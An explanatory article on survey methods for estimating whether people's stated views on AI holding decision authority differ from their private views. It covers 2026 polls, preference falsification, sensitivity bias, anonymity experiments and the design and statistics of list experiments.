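# Measuring private versus professed attitudes toward AI decision authority

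## What people say about AI making decisions, and what they might be hiding

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help public agencies identify fraudulent benefit claims and help doctors diagnose patients. In most such uses, a human still makes the final decision. Decision authority is the power to make that decision, as distinct from giving advice or doing a task that a human then approves. Pollsters now regularly ask the public questions related to whether AI should have this power, and the answers are mostly no.

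Each of those answers is a professed attitude, which is what a person says when someone could link the answer to them. A private attitude is what the same person would say if no one could make that link. Someone may tell an interviewer that humans should decide but privately be content to let a machine do it, or the other way round. Survey researchers have several methods for estimating the difference. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them. In randomized response, respondents use a coin or a die so that no one can tell what any one answer means. Other researchers pay people for accurate guesses about what others think, or compare what people say with what they hand over to AI. Most of the AI evidence from these methods concerns hidden use of AI tools, not approval of AI having authority.

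### The professed record of 2026

In June 2026, 52% of American adults said that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026). Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the following August, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

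Responses to a different question changed by eight points over the same year, compared with two points in the other series. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level of 40%. Among adults under 30 it rose from 36% to 47%, and the share of that group with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Both series measure mood rather than views on who should make decisions.

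Other 2026 questions come closer. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But "human control" can mean different things. A respondent could have in mind a caseworker's signature on a benefit letter or a way to stop a powerful model from escaping its makers' control, and these call for quite different policies.

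Of the 1,099 adult citizens who answered YouGov's *AI* (2026) in the spring, 5% trusted AI a great deal to "make ethical decisions" and 18% a fair amount. Another 28% answered "not much", 36% "not at all", and 13% were not sure. When the same respondents compared AI's present ability with that of professionals, 10% thought it better at judging court cases and 57% thought it worse. These questions covered trust and competence, and someone could think an AI judge competent but still object to having one.

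YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), fielded in the same week, asked whether publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do various things. For "recommend how people should vote", 73% chose "should not", 8% chose "should" and 17% said they did not know. Opposition was this widespread even though the proposal gives AI no authority, since the voter still votes.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults by live interviewers, has the clearest 2026 questions on authority. Eighty per cent of respondents would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% would be willing. Fifty-one per cent opposed using AI to select military targets and 36% favoured it. When asked to suppose it was proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than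 a human, 81% still preferred to rely on both together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. A preference for both does not show whose reading people think should count when the two disagree.

Meanwhile, AI use has risen. The same poll found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. In YouGov's data, 30% had sought health advice from AI, but only 27% thought AI tools should be allowed to provide medical information, even without a definitive diagnosis. These figures don't establish hypocrisy, because people can consult a source they distrust and check its information, and the group percentages don't show whether the users and the objectors are the same people. Asking AI for health advice also doesn't give it the authority to make decisions.

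### A ladder of authority

Much of the confusion in this record goes away when researchers specify in the question how much power the AI would have. Four levels cover most cases, and a claim for disability benefit illustrates them.

| Step | What happens to the claim | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | The system recommends paying or refusing, and a caseworker weighs this with the rest of the file | The caseworker |
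| AI decides subject to human approval | The system drafts a decision, which takes effect only when a caseworker signs it | The caseworker, at least formally |
| AI decides subject to appeal | The decision takes effect at once, and the claimant may ask a human to reopen it | The AI, unless the claimant objects |
| AI decides finally | The decision takes effect and no human can reverse it | The AI |

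Decision authority in the strict sense begins at the third step. The second step can amount to the same thing in practice, because a caseworker with two hundred drafts to sign in a morning may approve them all without reading them.

Support depends on how much authority AI is given. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence*, asked 1,115 Germans to rate six uses of AI in government on a five-point scale. From least to most authority, the uses were handling routine administrative tasks, handling complex ones, preparing political decisions, assisting members of parliament, taking decisions in place of politicians, and standing for election. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint. Support for the last two was very low, though about 10% of respondents gave scores of three or more. The items form a strong cumulative scale, meaning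 that people who accept a use that gives AI more authority generally accept those that give it less.

König's items, however, vary both the level of human involvement and the type of task. Assisting a member of parliament is advice, while performing a routine administrative task may involve no human at all, yet the German respondents liked the advice less. The stakes and political character of the task evidently affected their answers. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found a similar difference between tasks within administration alone. On a five-point scale, British respondents gave simple routine tasks an average of 2.72 and complex tasks 2.23, and Japanese respondents gave 3.08 and 2.75. Neither question specified whether an official would check the result.

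A Swiss survey separates the two better. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, described seven decisions, among them granting a loan, inviting someone to a job interview and releasing a prisoner, and for each one asked people to choose the best way to make it. The options kept the decision fixed and varied only the role of the AI. Averaged over the seven, the answers were these:

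| Preferred way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human decides, AI gives advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides, a human always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |

In the 2023 column, 73% of the Swiss accept AI in consequential decisions, and 92% want a human to make or check every one of them. Both statements are correct, and neither requires anyone to have hidden their views. These averages also cover wide differences between decisions. Only about 3% would accept AI without human oversight for stopping a patient's therapy. The Swiss options omit the appeal step, which matters because it is the lowest step at which an AI holds authority and a plausible way for an agency to introduce AI authority.

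Loose wording can also inflate measured support. Surveys by IE University in Spain suggested in 2021 that about half of Europeans would replace parliamentarians with AI, from roughly 45% in Germany to 65% in Spain. But König points out that the question combined giving seats to an AI with reducing the number of parliamentarians, so anyone fed up with politicians had a reason to agree.

In his regressions, general optimism about AI was by far the strongest predictor of support for using AI in administration and to assist politicians. For AI that replaces politicians, its weight fell by more than half, and people's ideas of what democracy should look like mattered more. A national survey series on the general mood about AI may therefore track opinion on the lesser roles tolerably well but be a poor guide to opinion on roles where AI would hold authority.

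### One person, three attitudes

Ruth is an invented library assistant whose brother lives on disability benefit. Her town proposes to let an AI system decide routine claims, with a right of appeal to a human. Ruth tells a telephone interviewer that only a person should decide such things. This is her professed attitude. But her brother's last claim waited four months for a caseworker, and if no one could trace the answer to her, she would say that the town should go ahead. This is her private attitude. She also supposes that about three in ten people in town would agree with her, which is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people think or do.

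There are two kinds of second-order beliefs, and they are easy to confuse. Ruth has expectations about what others do, such as how many of her neighbours already let a chatbot fill in their forms. She also has expectations about what others approve of, and so about how they would judge her if she spoke up. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, take this distinction from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and argue that it matters for how opinion changes.

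They also caution against picturing the private attitude as a hidden object inside the head. People usually share their minority views with a spouse or a closed online group and keep them from the wider public, so complete privacy is an idealisation. The definition used here still works fairly well despite this objection, since it refers to what Ruth would say under a particular condition. No survey ever quite meets that condition, because even a respondent alone at a screen may suspect that the polling company knows who she is.

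### Misstating one's own view and misjudging everyone else's

Ruth professes an attitude she doesn't privately hold. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. She may or may not also be wrong about what other residents privately think. If she is, and most residents make the same mistake, the town is in a state of pluralistic ignorance. Writers often confuse the two concepts. Ross and Wang cite a well-known review article that defines pluralistic ignorance as complying with a norm while privately rejecting it, which is much closer to preference falsification.

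In an invented town of 100 adults, either can occur without the other. Each figure is the number of adults who accept AI deciding routine claims if its decisions can be appealed.

| State of the town | Privately accept | Say they accept | Average guess of how many privately accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Falsification only | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Pluralistic ignorance only | 60 | 60 | 30 |
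| Both | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Falsification could occur without pluralistic ignorance if everyone knew their neighbours' real opinion but hid that they shared it, for fear of a powerful employer who disliked it. If residents would answer a pollster honestly but rarely discussed the subject, they could still misjudge the town's opinion from a few angry letters in the local paper. That would be pluralistic ignorance without falsification, and it doesn't require fear.

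An ordinary poll gives 30 in three of the four towns. Asking people to guess what others think distinguishes one of those three, but the first and last towns still score 30 on both questions. One of these two towns has no hidden views to find, while in the other at least 30 of the 70 people who say no would privately say yes, as Ruth would. Researchers need an estimate of the private figure to tell the two towns apart, which is the practical reason for the indirect methods.

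In Kuran's account of why people falsify their preferences, as Ross and Wang set it out, three things could affect Ruth's answer: what she would gain or lose from the policy itself, the reputation she earns by giving the approved answer (*R*), and the satisfaction she would take in speaking sincerely (*E*). The first has no effect because her one answer will not change the policy, so she misstates her view when *R* is greater than *E*. Because *R* varies with the audience, she may give different answers to a live interviewer, a web form and her brother.

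The distinction also matters for how fast opinion might change. Ross and Wang associate falsification with sudden reversals, which happen once people discover how many others were pretending. They associate pluralistic ignorance alone with slow, uneven change. They also mention that people who keep professing a view they don't hold sometimes come to believe it, which closes the gap between private and professed opinion without anyone speaking out.

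### Which way people might hide, and whether there is anything to hide

People answer with a particular audience in mind, which may be their workplace or social circle rather than the whole country, so they may hide either acceptance of AI or opposition to it. If eight in ten people want AI under human control, as the 2026 polls suggest, those who would gladly let it decide have some reason to keep quiet, much as some workers conceal their use of AI from their managers. But a caseworker whose agency has just bought an AI system may praise it while privately wanting it gone, and a young employee at a software firm may hide doubts to avoid sounding backward. In Switzerland in 2023, Baumann and colleagues found university graduates more accepting of AI than other people. The graduates may really be more accepting, but acceptance may also be the more respectable view to express in their circles.

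Opposite concealments can cancel out. Let *T* be the share who privately accept some proposal and *P* the share who say they do. Let *a* be the share of all respondents who accept it but deny this, and *b* the share who reject it but claim to accept it. Then

*P* = *T* − *a* + *b*.

The difference *P* − *T* is the sensitivity bias, the error that arises when people change their answers to suit a real or imagined audience. This bias can be zero even when some people are not candid. If *T* is 30% and *a* and *b* are both 10%, the poll gives the right figure although a fifth of the respondents misstated their view.

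Asking people whether they were candid does little to reveal concealed attitudes. König ended his questionnaire by asking respondents whether their answers were honest and fit for use, and filtered the data accordingly. This is a sensible way to screen out people who click through at random, but it is unlikely to catch someone who deliberately gave the respectable answer.

People may also have no settled view to hide. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected valuable ones. If the same people answered both items, at least 21% must have expected both (69.5 + 51.7 − 100). Those views are consistent, but someone who holds both could lean either way when asked for an overall verdict. Others have no position, such as the 23% of YouGov's respondents who were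 not sure how AI compares with professionals at judging court cases. Experience with AI may not settle people's views quickly. Katherine Ognyanova, commenting on the survey of 5,154 adults behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, observed that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge.

Someone without a settled view forms an answer on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind. They may answer a direct question and an indirect one differently without intending to mislead, and an analyst comparing the two answers can mistake the difference for concealment.

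### The quantities a researcher would need

To find out whether the professed record hides anything, a researcher first has to fix one proposition, with the decision and the step on the ladder both stated: for example, that an AI system should decide routine disability claims, subject to appeal to a human. For that proposition the researcher would want:

- the professed share *P*, with a note of who or what collected the answers;
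- the private share *T*, which no direct question can supply;
- the two flows *a* and *b*, or at least the bias *P* − *T* within groups that face different audiences;
- the average guess *G* about how many others privately accept the proposition, so that *G* − *T* measures the shared mistake;
- the share of people with no stable view, for instance those whose answers change when the same question comes round again a few weeks later.

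The question asking people to guess needs careful wording, because in any town where people misstate their views, the number who would say yes differs from the number who privately think yes.

All of these have sampling error, and the differences between them have more. Quinnipiac's poll has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If *P* and *T* were estimated independently, each with that margin, the gap between them would have a margin of about 4.7 points (3.3 times the square root of two). If 15% of Americans say they would work under an AI supervisor and the private figure were 19%, a study of that size could easily miss the difference. Methods that protect respondents by adding noise to their answers need even larger samples.

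## Testing whether the question is sensitive, and in which direction

Indirect methods protect respondents by making each answer harder to interpret, which also makes the estimates less precise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that a list experiment is typically about 14 times as variable as a direct question put to the same number of people. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is the better choice only when the bias in direct answers exceeds 5.6 percentage points, or 3.9 points with 2,000 respondents. A researcher therefore needs a rough idea of the size and direction of the bias before choosing a method.

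Simple arithmetic narrows the possibilities. If a share *T* of people privately accept a proposal, a fraction *f* of them deny it, and nobody else misreports their view, the poll understates acceptance by *T* × *f*. If 10% of people privately accept AI deciding benefit claims with no human able to reverse the decision, 56% of them would have to deny it to produce a bias of 5.6 points. If 30% accept it, 19% of them would have to deny it. Concealed opposition can bias the poll much more easily when most people object. If 90% privately object to a proposal, only about 6% of them would have to claim to accept it for the poll to overstate acceptance by the same amount.

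### Four conditions for a biased answer

Blair and colleagues argue that an answer suffers from sensitivity bias only if the respondent has an audience in mind, thinks the audience can learn or infer the answer, believes the audience prefers a particular answer, and expects bad consequences for giving a different one. If any of these four conditions fails, a direct question may work well.

Three hypothetical people are each asked about an AI making decisions that can be appealed to a human. A citizen is asked about disability claims, a judge about small claims in court, and an office worker about who gets which holiday dates. The entries below are educated guesses of the kind a researcher would write down before collecting data.

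| Condition | Citizen, phoned by a polling company | Judge, in a survey of the judiciary | Office worker, in a staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an audience in mind | The interviewer, or a spouse in the room | Other judges, court administrators, the press | Management |
| Thinks it can learn the answer | Yes | Possibly, since few judges share the same court, age and sex | Probably, if the link came by work email |
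| Believes it prefers one answer | Perhaps that humans should decide | Colleagues may prefer human judges, while administrators with a backlog may prefer AI | Whatever the firm has announced about AI |
| Expects a cost for another answer | Slight embarrassment | Loss of standing, or of promotion | Loss of promotion, or of the job |

Citizens have little reason to hide their views. Most Americans say they want AI under human control, so a respondent to a phone survey might guess that the interviewer does too. But the interviewer is a stranger they will talk to for only ten minutes, and a web survey has no interviewer at all.

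The judge has more to lose and is easier to identify. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, cite an estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth together are enough to identify 87% of Americans. A survey of a few hundred judges that records court and age offers little anonymity, even if its cover letter promises it.

For office workers, the size of the risk is clearer than the direction of the bias. An employer can punish a wrong answer in ways that a pollster can't, but which answer is wrong depends on the firm. Staff may understate their support for AI at a firm that has banned chatbots and overstate it at one that has just spent heavily on them. If a researcher pools staff from both kinds of firm, the opposite biases could cancel out.

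Blair and colleagues count respondents themselves as a possible audience for their answers. Someone who thinks of themselves as a responsible person may not like admitting, even on an anonymous form, that they would let a machine make a decision about a disabled stranger. Bursztyn and colleagues treat this concern for self-image as a separate motive from fear of material consequences and fear of what others will think. List experiments and randomized response don't address self-image, because they only hide answers from other people. Even a perfect measure of the private attitude would not remove the concern, since people can distort an answer that no one else will ever trace to them.

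### How large the bias usually is

To find out how much direct answers usually differ from list-experiment answers, Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment up to the end of 2017, published or not. They had usable data for 264 in which the original researchers had predicted a direction of bias. For each, they subtracted the list estimate from the direct estimate, so a negative number means people admitted to less when asked directly.

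| Topic | Predicted error in direct answers | Average difference, in points | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Underreporting | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Having voted | Overreporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
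| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| All topics | Underreporting | −3.5 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics | Overreporting | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

Contrary to their expectations, Blair and colleagues found almost no sign, on average, that people hide prejudice from interviewers. The largest biases appear on questions where a government might punish the answer. Individual topics also vary widely around these averages. For underreporting as a whole, the model estimates that the middle half of true biases lies between −11 and +4 points.

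These are differences between two survey methods, and the list experiment only approximates the truth. If respondents who want to hide something also deliberately miscount the list, both methods miss it and the difference looks small. The estimates are also noisy, which is another reason for caution. Blair and colleagues say the evidence rules out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most areas, but smaller biases that would matter in a close vote remain possible.

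Bursztyn and colleagues use a stricter standard, comparing each person's answer with a record of what that person did. In some studies, self-reports understated business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating by more than 50%. Among Ugandan firms that had evaded tax, 85% denied it. People who have done something disreputable often deny it, but hardly anyone falsely confesses. The pattern reverses for creditable behaviour. Carelessness alone would not produce this asymmetry. Self-reports on other topics were much more accurate. In five decades of Norwegian election surveys, 96% of answers about voting matched the official register, and errors in reports of educational qualifications were small.

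The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. The records cover behaviour, often behaviour that carries a penalty, while the prejudice studies cover attitudes that carry no legal penalty. Using a forbidden chatbot at work resembles the first group, and researchers could in principle check answers about it against software logs. A citizen's opinion about whether AI should decide benefit claims is closer to the second, and there is no record to check it against. These precedents suggest that a large hidden bias is much more likely for AI use at work than for public approval of AI authority. But they are only analogies, and testing a particular question takes few resources.

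### Changing the audience to see whether answers move

The test adds one screen to a survey. A random half of respondents read that nobody will be able to connect their answers to them, and the other half read that other people will see individual answers. Everyone then answers the same questions. If the two halves differ by more than chance would explain, the expected audience affects the answers, and the sign of the difference shows in which direction.

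Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, used this design to study whether American students profess political views that they don't privately hold. The experiment ran at two University of California campuses in three waves, in 2019, 2022 and 2023, with a final sample of 1,699 undergraduates, according to the online appendix. A preliminary survey of other students established which topics were sensitive on campus and which answer to each was more acceptable. Braghieri used the results to choose ten sensitive statements, on subjects such as reparations for slavery and preferred gender pronouns, and five placebo statements, on subjects such as import tariffs and whether to keep the penny.

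An earlier version of the paper, Braghieri (2021), describes the two screens. Both told students that about 200 other students would see results from the survey. The private screen said that only aggregate results would be shared and that not even the research team would match answers to people. The public screen said that individual answers would be shared, and that students didn't need to type their names because the laboratory's system already had them. At the second campus, another screen then showed the student's first and last name. Students rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10. Braghieri removed all identifying details before sharing anything, so no one's views were exposed.

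In the 2019 wave, students in the public condition answered the sensitive statements an average of 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end. Private answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points on the 0–10 scale, so a shift of that size would be roughly 0.6 of a point. The shift is modest, but a few lines of text produced it, and the students who moved were mostly those who disagreed with the campus norm. Moderates and conservatives shifted significantly more than liberals, so the gap in opinion between the two groups was one and a half times as wide in private as in public.

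This unevenness makes the distortion hard to correct. If every student inflated their answers by the same amount, a reader could subtract it. When only some do, a public answer of 8 may come from someone who thinks 8 or from someone who thinks 5 and worries what classmates will think. Braghieri compared how informative public and private answers were about students' characteristics and their behaviour when money was at stake, such as how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a charity. Public answers were 30% to 50% less informative, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an account from Braghieri's university.

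Morales and Samahita (2023), in *Can Social Pressure Stifle Free Speech?*, found a similar shift outside the campus. Across two online experiments with 3,152 Americans, they asked about trans women in sport and about whether people are too sensitive over race. Some participants knew, as they answered, that the researchers might ask to post their opinion and name on social media. Those participants reported more left-wing views, and political independents accounted for most of the change. The effect disappeared among people who had just read about others losing their jobs over online posts. Morales and Samahita also distinguish conformity from silence, since someone under pressure can decline to speak instead of changing what they say. In a survey, silence means skipping the question or ticking "not sure", so an analyst should also compare those rates between the two halves.

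An AI version could follow the same steps. A short preliminary survey would ask members of the relevant group which answer they think the people around them would find more acceptable. The main survey would then ask the authority question, specifying the step on the ladder, alongside a few placebo items that nobody cares about. If answers to the placebo items also change, the public screen is affecting something other than social pressure, such as how carefully people read. If about 30% agree with the proposal, splitting 1,000 people into two groups gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points, and splitting 2,000 gives the same chance of detecting a difference of about 6. By Blair and colleagues' calculation, a bias would have to be 16 points for a study of 1,000 people to have the same chance of detecting it by comparing a list experiment with a direct question.

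The public screen has to name an audience that respondents worry about. Two hundred fellow students are enough for a campus study, but office workers worry about their manager, and a researcher can't ethically tell them that their manager will see what they think of the firm's new software. Naming peers at other companies would be safer, but it would test sensitivity less well.

The difference between the halves also doesn't equal the sensitivity bias in an ordinary poll. Few polls threaten to show people's answers to their peers, so the public half probably exaggerates the usual pressure. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest treating public answers as an upper bound on socially desirable responding. They also warn that private answers may still be some way from the truth, because of self-image or because respondents don't believe the promise of anonymity. A long, solemn promise can make things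 worse by alerting people that the question is delicate.

Even an experienced pollster probably could not reliably guess which questions need this treatment. In *Inference from Biased Polls*, Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) paid people to predict others' choices after seeing what a sample claimed they would choose. The predictors were sensibly sceptical of the claims, but their scepticism did not match the direction or size of the actual exaggeration. Students who forecast the results of Braghieri's 2019 wave predicted the average shift fairly well but were poor at predicting who shifted. Many expected white and male students to distort their answers the most, but the shift varied by political ideology instead. The forecasters in both studies were lay people, not survey researchers, but commentators who feel sure that people are secretly more relaxed about AI than they admit have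 no better evidence.

### Hidden use and inflated enthusiasm at work

The four conditions most plausibly hold for AI in the workplace, and 2026 workplace reports point in both directions. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 25,000 people, which found that nearly 10% of British workers had used AI tools that their employer forbids or would frown on. In the survey, 63% had used AI at work. If that 63% includes all the unauthorised users, then unauthorised users make up about one in seven AI users.

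Workers have reasons to keep quiet about using AI. Paul Lee, who ran the survey, spoke of a "stigma" around AI at work, and 63% of respondents worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. Admitting that a chatbot wrote the quarterly report gives the manager a reason to think so. Workers can also face formal discipline. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff for using AI against the force's rules and getting round blocked sites through personal accounts.

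According to that article's headline, workers "hide" their AI use, but the Deloitte figure counts unauthorised use, and a worker may break a rule openly. The figure is also self-reported, and comparisons with records show the most denial on questions about behaviour that could get people into trouble. If half of those who had used a forbidden tool denied it, a reported 10% would mean a true 20%, a bias of 10 points.

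Other figures in the article are much higher. Microsoft put unauthorised use at 71%. Cyberhaven, a data security firm that tracks data movements across hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees reached AI through personal accounts. Cyberhaven's number comes from observed behaviour, so denial can't affect it, but it covers only the companies the firm monitors, and using a personal account isn't always against the rules. All three organisations have a commercial interest in the subject, since Deloitte advises companies on adopting technology, Microsoft sells approved AI tools, and Cyberhaven sells protection against leaks. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check carefully what each organisation counted as unauthorised. The range from 10% to 71% probably reflects differences in definition more than differences in candour.

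Workers can also feel pressure to exaggerate how much AI helps them. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026), published in November by the technology site TechRadar, reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them and feel pushed to use it even when it slows them down. This is evidence that misreporting can run in that direction, but it doesn't show that exaggeration and concealment are equally common. One worker might do both, hiding the chatbot on their phone while praising the assistant that the company paid for. A staff survey that asked only "How useful do you find AI?" would mix the two.

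Deloitte, Microsoft and Cyberhaven measured AI use, and Hale's report is about claimed benefits, so none of this shows what workers think about AI holding authority. Someone who secretly drafts emails with a chatbot may be horrified at the idea of one deciding their pay. The workplace evidence does show that employees have an audience that can penalize them for the wrong answer about AI, and any staff survey question about AI authority has the same problem.

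### When a direct anonymous question is enough

Making a survey more private is often the remedy that loses the least precision, because it adds no noise to the answers. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, 4.2% of respondents interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who filled in a web form. Dropping questions that could identify people, such as their age or workplace, helps in the same way.

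A workable rule is to ask directly, on an anonymous form that respondents complete alone, unless they have good reason to doubt the anonymity and the plausible bias is also large enough that an indirect method would do better with the sample the researcher can afford. For a list experiment of standard design, the bias must exceed 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents or 3.9 points with 2,000.

The public-versus-private test can show how large the bias might plausibly be if the researcher uses the far end of the confidence interval, not the estimate, and analyzes groups that face different audiences separately. With 2,000 people in a group, about 30% agreement and no observed difference, the interval would still reach about 4 points. That is low enough to rule out a list experiment with 1,000 people, but not quite low enough to rule out one with 2,000. If the test shows a large difference and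 respondents have no reason to distrust the private screen, the researcher should use the private screen for everyone.

By this rule, researchers can usually ask citizens the disability-claims question directly in a national web survey. Judges need a form that doesn't record their court, and a researcher who must have that information should consider an indirect method if there are enough judges. A direct question is hard to defend for office workers answering through their employer's system, especially if it is about tools they aren't supposed to use.

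## Designing and analysing a list experiment

Political scientists use the list experiment far more than any other indirect questioning method, according to Blair and colleagues. A random half of respondents read a few harmless statements and report how many they agree with. The other half do the same with a list that adds one sensitive statement. Someone who answers "three" hasn't revealed which three. Because respondents are split at random, both halves should agree with the harmless statements equally often, and any difference between their average counts should come from the sensitive statement.

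### Writing the two lists

The sensitive statement could be "An AI system should make the final decision on benefit claims". It measures approval of AI holding authority rather than approval of using AI, and it is short, which helps respondents keep a running count. Its weakness is the word "final", because some respondents will assume that a human can still hear an appeal and others won't. A researcher who cares about that difference needs two versions of the statement, each shown to a separate group of respondents.

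The harmless statements are called control items. Four of them might look like this, with percentages that a pilot survey would replace:

| Control item | Expected agreement | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit letters should use plain language | 90% | Almost everyone can count at least one |
| People should have to renew their claims every month | 10% | Almost nobody can count them all |
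| The government should spend more on benefits | 45% | Forms an opposed pair with the next item |
| The government should spend less on benefits | 30% | Nobody consistent agrees with both |

The list includes common and rare items because supporters lose its protection if they agree with all or none of the other items. Anyone who reports five out of five has admitted to accepting AI decisions. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) describes two resulting lies. In a ceiling effect, someone who agrees with everything reports four instead of five. In a floor effect, someone who agrees only with the sensitive statement reports zero instead of one, because the other items are so unpopular that even a count of one looks like an admission. Both lies lower the estimate. With four unrelated items that each split opinion evenly, one supporter in sixteen would face the ceiling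 and another one in sixteen the floor. If true support were 25% and every supporter at the ceiling or floor lied, the estimate would fall by about 3 points.

Blair and Imai also mention respondents who agree with none of the statements but avoid answering zero, because zero would show that they reject the sensitive one. This lie raises the estimate, and it could matter in a staff survey at a firm that has just bought an AI system, where employees may want to hide their opposition.

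Respondents should also answer the control items the same way whether or not the AI statement is on the list. Blair and Imai recommend unambiguous items on which people already have strong opinions. "Offices should settle claims within a week" would be a poor choice, since it may seem more realistic beside a statement about AI. Items about football or the weather would avoid that problem, but they would make the AI statement stand out.

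The survey software then assigns each person to a list at random, shuffles the order of the items and asks only for the count. It is better to have people type the number than click on it, so that those who are rushing don't all choose the same option. Lists can also reduce refusals. In a 1994 American survey that Blair and Imai analyse, 6.5% of respondents did not answer a direct question about affirmative action, while everyone answered the list version.

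### From counts to an estimate

As before, *T* is the share of people who privately accept the proposal. The standard estimate of it is a difference in means:

*T̂* = (average count with five items) − (average count with four items)

If the averages are 2.00 and 1.75, the estimate is 0.25, or 25%. Its variance is

Var(*T̂*) = *s*₅²/*n*₅ + *s*₄²/*n*₄

where *s* is the standard deviation of the counts in each half and *n* is the number of people in it.

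Suppose 2,000 people take part, 1,000 in each group, and the item counts in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, roughly what four unrelated, evenly split items produce. The variance of the estimate is 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.002, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.045. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so an estimate of 25% has a range of 16% to 34%. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points. The list experiment would need about 43,000 people to match that, about 21 times as many. Blair and colleagues' factor of 14 assumes counts that vary less and 50% support.

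Most of this noise comes from opinions on plain language and public spending, which the researcher isn't trying to measure, and half the sample never sees the AI statement.

Detecting concealment means comparing the list estimate with a direct answer. If earlier polls have measured the direct answer so precisely that its error is negligible, a gap must be about 2.8 times the list estimate's standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 10-point gap therefore requires about 3,100 people, and a 5-point gap about 12,600. Blair and colleagues find that sensitivity bias is typically below 10 points, so a list experiment of ordinary size will usually miss it.

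Comparisons between groups need even larger samples. If half of the 2,000 respondents had claimed benefits and half had not, private support in the two groups would have to differ by about 25 points for the same chance of detection. Even with the lower noise that Blair and colleagues assume, the difference would have to exceed 20 points.

### Three assumptions and their tests

The difference in means is right on average if three assumptions hold. First, people are randomly assigned to the lists. Second, adding the sensitive statement doesn't change their answers to the other items (no design effect). Third, they count the sensitive statement if and only if they agree with it (no lying).

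*Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) explains that the usual check on random assignment is to compare the two halves on other important variables in the survey. Software rarely gets the assignment wrong, but people may drop out of one half more often than the other, so an analyst should also compare completion rates.

Blair and Imai's test for design effects relies on the fact that an extra item can only leave a person's count unchanged or raise it by one. The share answering zero, for example, can't truly be higher with the longer list. They applied the test to the first list experiment in political science, part of a 1991 American survey on race. Respondents heard three things that might make people angry, such as a higher petrol tax, and half also heard "a black family moving next door to you". The share who said nothing on the list upset them was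 1.7 percentage points higher with the longer list. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.022, against a cut-off of 0.025), so adding the fourth item had probably changed how people answered the other three.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a list works. The test can miss sizeable design effects when about half of respondents agree with the sensitive statement, and a larger sample helps little. It also misses design effects that cancel out because some people raise their counts and others lower them by the same amount. It has the most power when support is very low or very high. Support for AI making final decisions is probably low, which helps the test detect a design effect if the AI statement makes people lower their counts.

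Researchers can't test directly for lying because they don't know anyone's true answer. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (Aronow, Coppock and colleagues, 2013) describes a partial check that uses people who admit to the sensitive view when asked directly. Among these people, adding the sensitive statement to the list should raise the average count by exactly one. If it doesn't, at least one assumption has failed.

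They tried this on 1,014 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey covered five topics, three of which were not sensitive. When the direct questions came first, two topics failed. For example, among people who said they watched the news channel CNN, adding CNN to the list raised the average count by only 0.70 instead of the expected 1. Hardly anyone has a reason to hide watching CNN, so the shortfall more likely came from miscounting or carelessness than from shame.

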